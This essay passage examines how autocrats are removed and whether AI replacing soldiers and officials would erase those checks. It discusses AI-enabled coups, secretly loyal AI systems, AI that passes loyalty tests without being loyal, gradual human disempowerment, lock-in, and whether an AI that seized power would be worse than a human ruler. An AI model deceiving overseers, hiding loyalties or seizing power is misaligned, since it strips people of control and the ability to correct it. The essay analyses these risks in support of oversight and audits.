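Protests and coups are often parts of the same event. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called. The army soon refused to keep shooting at protesters, and within days a military court tried him and soldiers executed him. Svolik classes his fall as an uprising. In Algeria, President Abdelaziz Bouteflika resigned in April 2019, after weeks of protests, because the army had called for him to be declared unfit to rule. He had promised the day before to leave by the end of the month.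 The generals forced him out, but they probably would not have acted without the protests. Counting only who removed the ruler can therefore understate the public's role.

### When an autocrat dies in office

A ruler's natural death seldom ends the regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. The ruler's colleagues want to keep their positions, and a long illness gives them time to agree on a successor. Usually no protest movement is ready to exploit the transition. Policy can still change a great deal, as it did in China after Mao, but insiders decide how much.

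Assassinations are harder to study because people are more likely to try to kill a leader when the country is already in trouble, which makes countries without attempts a poor comparison. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) instead compared attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Of the 298 attempts they found between 1875 and 2004, 59 killed the leader. If luck largely decides whether a leader survives an attempt, the two groups of countries should have been similar beforehand, and later differences are probably effects of the death.

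Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after their leader was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt. The difference was still visible ten years later. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on their countries' institutions.

The estimate is statistically significant but is based on few cases, since only some of the 59 leaders were autocrats. If 40 were, for example, 13 percentage points would be about five countries, and different outcomes in two or three of them would have changed the estimate considerably.

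The comparison is also between killings and failed attempts, so it doesn't show how a killing compares with no attempt. Jones and Olken found signs that failed attempts slightly reduce the chance of democracy, perhaps because the surviving leader becomes more repressive. If a failed attempt lowered that chance by 2 percentage points, a killing would raise it by 11 points rather than 13 compared with no attempt. About four in five attempts failed, so the small harm was much more common than the larger benefit.

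The two groups may also differ by more than luck. A ruler with loyal guards is more likely to survive an attempt and may also be better able to resist democracy. Autocrats can also hide failed attempts, or invent them as an excuse to arrest opponents, so the record of failures is less reliable than the record of deaths. Jones and Olken reduced this problem by concentrating on serious attempts, but no historian can remove it completely.

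The finding is compatible with the evidence on natural deaths, because even a 13-point increase leaves most autocracies in place. That increase is also an average. Jones and Olken found that assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts already under way. In April 1994, within hours of the killing of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, extremists in the government and army began a genocide that killed at least half a million people.

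### Does the fear of removal restrain rulers?

A contested autocrat has to respect his allies' share of power because they might overthrow him. This protects the allies, but it protects the public only if the allies want the public treated well. Fear of overthrow may also make a ruler more violent, especially if he expects to lose much more than office.

As Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, points out, what happens to leaders afterwards depends heavily on how they lose office. Miller's figures, which Dahl and Gleditsch cite, show the size of the difference. Within a year, 2 percent of leaders who left office by regular means were in prison or dead at someone else's hands, compared with 37 percent of those who left irregularly. Geddes and colleagues examined how many dictators avoided exile, prison and death when their regimes fell:

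| Kind of regime | If a new autocracy followed | If democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

The leader of a ruling party has a fairly good reason to negotiate a move to democracy. A personalist ruler has much less reason, because even if he does, he will probably end up in exile, in prison or dead.

A simple calculation shows how this affects repression. Suppose that a ruler has a 10 percent chance of losing office this year, and that arresting his critics would reduce it to 5 percent but cost him 2 units in lost trade and foreign aid. If losing office means a comfortable retirement, he might value the loss at 10 units. If it means prison or death, he might value it at 100. The arrests are then worth:

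with a safe retirement: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

without one: 0.05 × 100 = 5

He leaves his critics alone in the first case and arrests them in the second, although his risk of losing office is the same in both.

Which measures protect a ruler also depends on whom he fears. Lowering food prices or allowing an opposition party may reduce the danger of a mass uprising, but these concessions do little to stop a coup, whereas a purge might. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's findings on how rulers respond to the two threats. After part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016, his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including thousands of teachers.

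Fear of removal restrains a ruler best when he can keep his post by treating people well and can expect to live safely if he loses it. Elections come closest to meeting both conditions. Coups usually meet neither, so a constant threat of one is a poor substitute for an election, though it may be the only check an autocrat's allies have on him.

Making it safer for rulers to leave also gives them less reason to avoid crimes, because they expect to escape punishment. Chile's military ruler, Augusto Pinochet, lost a referendum in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990. An amnesty that his government had decreed in 1978 covered many of its crimes, and he stayed on as commander of the army for another eight years. Chileans got their democracy back without a war, while the families of people his government had killed waited for trials. In October 1998, seven months after he gave up his command,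 British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. The arrest gave some of those families hope, but also gave other dictators a reason to doubt any promise of a safe retirement.

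## Would these checks hold if AI replaced the people rulers rely on?

A dictator who cannot retire safely has to stay in office until he dies, and to do that he must keep enough people loyal. Pinochet needed soldiers to guard his prisons, officials to run the country and taxpayers to pay for both. If machines could do this work, a ruler might stay in power even with almost everybody refusing to help him.

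Rulers have always needed other people for force, administration and income, and those people could sometimes refuse together. AI could eventually supply all three. A mutiny or a strike would then do the ruler little harm, so he would have little reason to fear one.

Dependence never restrained rulers as reliably as this argument suggests, since slave owners depended on their slaves and still treated them brutally. The rest of the argument is a forecast that nobody has been able to test, because every government still relies on human soldiers and officials.

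A ruler could gain a good deal of freedom long before machines replaced everyone. Suppose that an illegal order needs n people to carry it out, that any of them can stop it, and that each refuses with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that the order succeeds is:

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing an order, and a single refusal stops it. An order that needs a hundred people then succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 60 percent if the order needs ten people and 86 percent if it needs three. Real people influence each other, and many orders can survive a few refusals, so a ruler would gain less from a smaller staff than these figures suggest.

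Soldiers can each decide whether to obey an order, but drones running copies of the same AI system would mostly respond the same way. If the system obeys illegal orders, the ruler has an army that won't refuse them on grounds of conscience. If its developers have trained it to refuse such orders, and the training works, the whole army may refuse at once.

### Sudden seizures of power

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could use AI to take over a country. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. The head of an AI company could secretly train a system to serve him, then sell it to an unsuspecting army. Or a small group with far more capable AI than anyone else could use it to plan a coup, break into opponents' computers or design new weapons.

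Coup plotters could succeed by automating only part of the army, since successful coups have often used only a few units while other soldiers waited to see who would win. South Korea's attempted martial law in December 2024 failed partly because soldiers hesitated outside the National Assembly and their commander did not carry out the order to drag members out. Machines that followed that order could have cleared the chamber before the members voted to lift martial law.

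However, a ruler who replaces his generals with AI systems has to trust those systems. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that anyone who attempted such a coup would probably make it easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take power instead, because he could not easily use people to control them during the attempt. This is a new form of the dictator's dilemma, because an AI system that passes every loyalty test may have learned to pass the tests without being loyal.

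He would also still need engineers to run the data centres, supply the electricity and repair the drones. Like Iran's oil workers in 1978, they would be few but hard to replace. This check would last only until machines could do the engineers' work. Even before then, he could weaken it by paying a few hundred engineers extremely well, as selectorate theory would predict.

### Losing influence slowly

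In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without a coup or even a plot. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. People can easily overlook how much this need matters because no society has ever been without it.

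A shop sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer pay for most of that spending. Companies would have less reason to make what people want, and workers could no longer gain much by striking.

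Governments would change in a similar way. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies depends less on its citizens' skills and earnings. Automated police forces cannot sympathise with a crowd, and automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Laws that machines write and interpret might become too complicated for citizens or even politicians to follow. People might still vote, but they would have less influence over what the government did.

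This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A minister may automate an office because machines work all night and don't take bribes, and a general may automate his army because a neighbouring country has done so. Each decision could bring benefits, such as less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues think that people who resisted would lose out to competitors who did not.

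People could live comfortably and still lose control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder future in which people have income and entertainment but little say, and a worse one in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

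Kulveit and colleagues probably overstate how much governments have treated people better because they needed them. They say states provided mass schooling because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. But one of the studies they cite for this, by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, argues that governments often built schools after violent uprisings to teach obedience. Kulveit and colleagues also use oil-rich states to show what happens when a government no longer needs taxpayers, but the evidence that oil turns democracies into autocracies is weak.

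Norway kept its democracy after it found oil, so a government can stop needing much of its citizens' money without taking away their rights. But oil replaced only income, and Norway still needed police, judges and clerks, who could have refused to help a prime minister who cancelled an election. AI could replace the taxpayers and the police at about the same time, and no country has experienced that.

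### Could other checks take over?

AI might spread widely enough for citizens to use it against a ruler. In a Hadza camp, bullying was dangerous because every man had weapons, and cheap AI could likewise help people find evidence of corruption or organise a strike. This would work only if people with a little AI could resist a ruler with far more. A million citizens with an assistant on their phones could not match a government with the largest data centres and an army of drones.

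In a reply to a reader of *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that technology could make mistreating people more dangerous, because sabotage becomes more effective as societies become more complex. He concludes that a high-tech society can't tolerate even a small number of skilled people who are angry enough to cause massive damage. This would give a ruler a reason to keep people content even if he no longer needed their work, but also a reason to watch them constantly, which AI would make much cheaper. If saboteurs could threaten everyone, many citizens might welcome the surveillance.

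Rival countries will have AI too, and several with similar capabilities could stop any one ruler from taking over the world. But this would not necessarily help the people inside each country. Competition between countries has protected subjects when rulers needed skilled settlers, reliable taxpayers or willing soldiers. If machines supplied a country's wealth and military strength, a ruler who treated his people well would gain no advantage over one who neglected them. He might even fall behind, because he would be spending money on schools and pensions that his rival spent on computers.

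Competition inside a country may help more. If several companies supply AI to a government, and no single company controls all its police and weapons, a plotter has to corrupt several systems. But rivals who can block each other will not necessarily protect anyone else, as was true of the great nobles of France.

The best reason for hope is that democratic institutions already protect many people whose work nobody needs. Most retired people do not work or serve in the army, yet governments pay them pensions and politicians compete for their votes. So a group can keep its voting rights after it stops being useful to the state. But the police and soldiers who uphold pensioners' rights are human beings, many with elderly parents. If a ruler cancelled elections, pensioners would need somebody else to resist him.

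Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that governments, markets and culture would correct one another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can buy what they need again, but they now depend on a government that hardly depends on them, which makes control of the state more important. AI companies may also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades.

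An income for everyone may still be a good idea, but a country should secure its courts and elections before most citizens depend on such payments, because citizens will have less power to demand those protections afterwards.

### Lock-in

The greatest danger is lock-in, where nobody can displace a ruler, a regime or a set of values. History has no complete example. Autocrats have lost power because insiders turned on them, crowds filled the streets, a foreign army invaded or they died. AI could weaken all these threats. Machines could replace the insiders, monitor the crowds and defend the border. They could also keep following the ruler's instructions after his death.

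A regime would not need perfect security to last a very long time. The median autocrat in Svolik's data ruled for three and a half years, which corresponds to a risk of about 18 percent a year if the risk stays constant. If AI reduced the risk to 0.1 percent a year, half of such regimes would still be in power after:

ln(0.5) / ln(0.999) ≈ 693 years

Even such a tiny risk would eventually bring most of these regimes down, so a permanent one would also have to survive wars, accidents and its own machines. Nobody knows whether that is possible. But for the people living under it, a regime that lasted seven centuries would be little different from a permanent one.

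### What would a ruler do if nobody could remove him?

Much of the cruelty of past rulers came from fear. Stalin killed colleagues who might have replaced him, and modern dictators arrest critics who might start an uprising. Davidson (2025) suggests in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a ruler with advanced technology, plenty of everything and no rivals would have less reason to harm people. A selfish person might then behave better after securing power than while seeking it.

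Such a ruler would gain nothing by arresting his critics, since they could not threaten him. He would also have no need to force people to work. Leopold's agents took hostages in the Congo to make villagers collect rubber, which machines could do instead. But because the agents needed this labour, they also had a reason to keep enough villagers alive to do it. A ruler who needs nobody's labour may see people mainly as occupants of land he could use for something else.

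A ruler who no longer relied on other people could still afford to be generous to them. Wei Dai once expected people to become more altruistic as they grew richer, because they would run out of selfish things to buy. He asked why someone who owned a large part of a solar system could not satisfy 99 percent of his selfish desires with less than 1 percent of his resources. He noted that billionaires already spend a smaller share of their income on themselves than other people do. Dai made an exception for status symbols, since people can always compete to own more than others. He later became more pessimistic about human altruism in general, partly because he had learned more about Chinese history.

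Barnett is not convinced that wealth has this effect, and says he has seen no strong defence of the idea. A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out that people keep expanding what they count as a basic need. Two centuries ago nobody would have called air conditioning a necessity, and a billionaire may feel he needs staff to clean his mansion. The commenter suggested that the benefit of extra wealth shrinks but never reaches zero.

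A simple model shows what this would mean. Suppose a ruler owns W units and cares a little about other people, with weight a. He keeps s for himself, gives away the rest, and chooses s to make this as large as possible:

(1 − a) × ln(s) + a × ln(W − s)

He gives away aW. If a is 1 percent, he gives away 1 percent of what he owns however rich he becomes, so wealth does not make him more altruistic. But if AI made the economy a thousand times larger, 1 percent of it would be ten times today's entire economy, and his subjects could live very well on what he gave them.

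But they would be safe only if he wanted nothing from them that conflicted with their welfare. Dearnaley doubts that virtual palaces and servants would satisfy a dictator whose mind ran on a computer, since he would still want admiration and obedience. Technology can't supply these as it supplies palaces, because a ruler who wants everyone to kneel has to make them do it.

Mao is a more useful example than a dictator who loved luxury, because he launched the Great Leap Forward to transform China, and a larger personal fortune would not have changed that. AI could have given him more accurate harvest estimates, which might have prevented part of the famine. But better information would not have been enough, since he punished Peng Dehuai for telling him that the policy was failing. He might have continued after the famine if no one had been able to make him stop.

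Abundance would probably remove some motives for cruelty, especially fear and greed, but not the wish to dominate or to remake society. It would also remove the ruler's practical reasons for restraint. His subjects' lives would then depend almost entirely on his values, and we can learn very little about those from the experiments with ten dollars or a lost wallet.

### Would rule by a human be better than rule by AI?

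In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson leans towards the view that an AI that had seized power for itself would be better than a bad human ruler, though many people assume the opposite. His first reason is that people and AIs acquire their values differently. Natural selection often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody catches them. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor their systems far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson thinks current AI systems are already kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

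But most people and most AI systems will never take over the world, so the right comparison is between the kind of person who would seize power and the kind of AI that would, not between the average person and the average AI. This selection effect can reverse the result. Davidson illustrates it with two curves, and invented numbers can also show it.

Suppose moral quality follows a bell curve in each group. Humans have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems are better on average, at 1, but nobody knows much about their values, so their standard deviation is 3. Only those with a score below −2 seize power. For a group with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average score of those below the threshold is:

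μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (−2 − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below it.

| Group | Average of all | Share who seize power | Average of those who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 16% | −3.6 |

In this example, AI systems are better than humans on average, but the ones that seize power are worse than the humans who do. This is because AI systems vary more, so more of them fall far below the threshold.

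Davidson then argues that this picture is misleading, because bad goals are not the main reason an AI would take over. An AI with excellent goals might seize power to pursue them if it had no respect for laws or for people's control over it. Developers try to make AI systems corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down. A takeover would prove that this training had failed, but the attempt to give the AI good values might still have partly worked.

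Davidson is less hopeful about the humans. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and those willing to seize power are more likely to have dark triad traits. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI, even one with strange goals. He adds that an AI capable of taking over would be too competent to make disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler could also avoid them by following an AI's advice.

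Davidson admits that today's systems may be a poor guide to future ones. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks such as writing software, where a program checks the result. This rewards productivity more than kindness. An AI whose strongest drives were to finish projects on time and avoid wasting resources might fill the future with activity that nobody valued.

Some readers thought this problem was worse than Davidson allows. One argued that trained systems often learn a different goal from the one their developers intended. Davidson had claimed that an AI would care about things humans can understand, because people and machines divide the world into similar concepts. Another reader replied that the objection does not refute this claim, since humans might still understand a goal the developers did not intend. The objector accepted the criticism. In simple cases, such as a program that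 learned to identify measuring rulers instead of tumours, researchers can usually work out the mistaken goal. The objector expected this to become harder as systems grew more complex, but admitted this was only an intuition.

Readers also disagreed about extinction. Almost no competent person wants to kill everyone, whereas an AI might do so because people were in its way. One reader replied that no human has ever had the power to try. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and he might have killed almost everyone if machines could have replaced them. His opponent answered that people's desires are mostly about other people, so even a terrible ruler would want some of them around. That is not very reassuring, because he might want them to cower. Still, survivors might one day live under something better, which extinction would make impossible.

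Davidson's optimism assumes that an AI that seized power would have gained at least some concern for people from its training, and nobody yet knows how likely that is. If the AI had none, a human ruler would probably be less bad.

The comparison can also distract from the best outcome, in which nobody takes over. Someone might try to justify seizing power by saying he would keep it from an AI. The reader of *AI-enabled coups* who warned about trusting machines thought a human seizure would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over, because the attempt would also help misaligned AI. A would-be ruler's claim to be the safer choice therefore deserves little weight.

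### Machines that refuse

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse some orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, quotes its passage on power, which compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

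This is a direct attempt to preserve the old check after machines replace the people who provided it. It could even work better than human conscience, because a ruler cannot bribe a machine or threaten its family. But an AI might not recognize a coup as easily as a soldier who can see the crowd in front of him, because a plotter could divide the coup into small tasks and give the AI only harmless-looking ones, such as planning a delivery route. The AI would also have to judge which uses of power are illegitimate. That would have been fairly easy in Seoul and much harder in El Salvador, where the legislature and the new judges approved each step.

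The people who train an AI can also retrain it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says it is much too early to make Anthropic's constitution for Claude difficult to amend, because circumstances will change and the document is at best a second draft. Keeping it easy to amend is sensible while developers are still finding mistakes, but it means the document cannot firmly bind Anthropic. Lawfare makes the related criticism that a real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's does not set out to do this. A ruler could also use another company's AI.

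Making the refusals impossible to change would create a different danger. If the AI had learned the wrong values, nobody could correct it, and it might treat a lawful government as an illegitimate one. A safer design would let an AI refuse to take part in something without letting it resist correction. Several independent groups would then have to approve important changes to its training, so that no single person could remove the refusals.

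Outside auditors could help enforce such a rule. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the most capable ones. Auditors would need to examine how a company trained its system, because a system with a hidden loyalty might pass ordinary tests. They would also need to be independent, for the same reason that a mayor should not appoint his own auditors.

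Kulveit and colleagues propose measures against the slower loss of influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue and measure how many important decisions people still make. Citizens could have their own AI representatives to argue for their interests. But limits on AI cost money, so companies and countries have a reason to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for solving the whole problem.

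By autumn 2026, the main American developers had promised some outside scrutiny. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pledged to do the same. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

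The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The promise that governments made in Berlin to protect the people of the Congo was binding in roughly the same sense. The measures reported so far apply to the companies, not to a president who might want to use their AI against his opponents. Trump said he himself would choose the person who oversees the accord.
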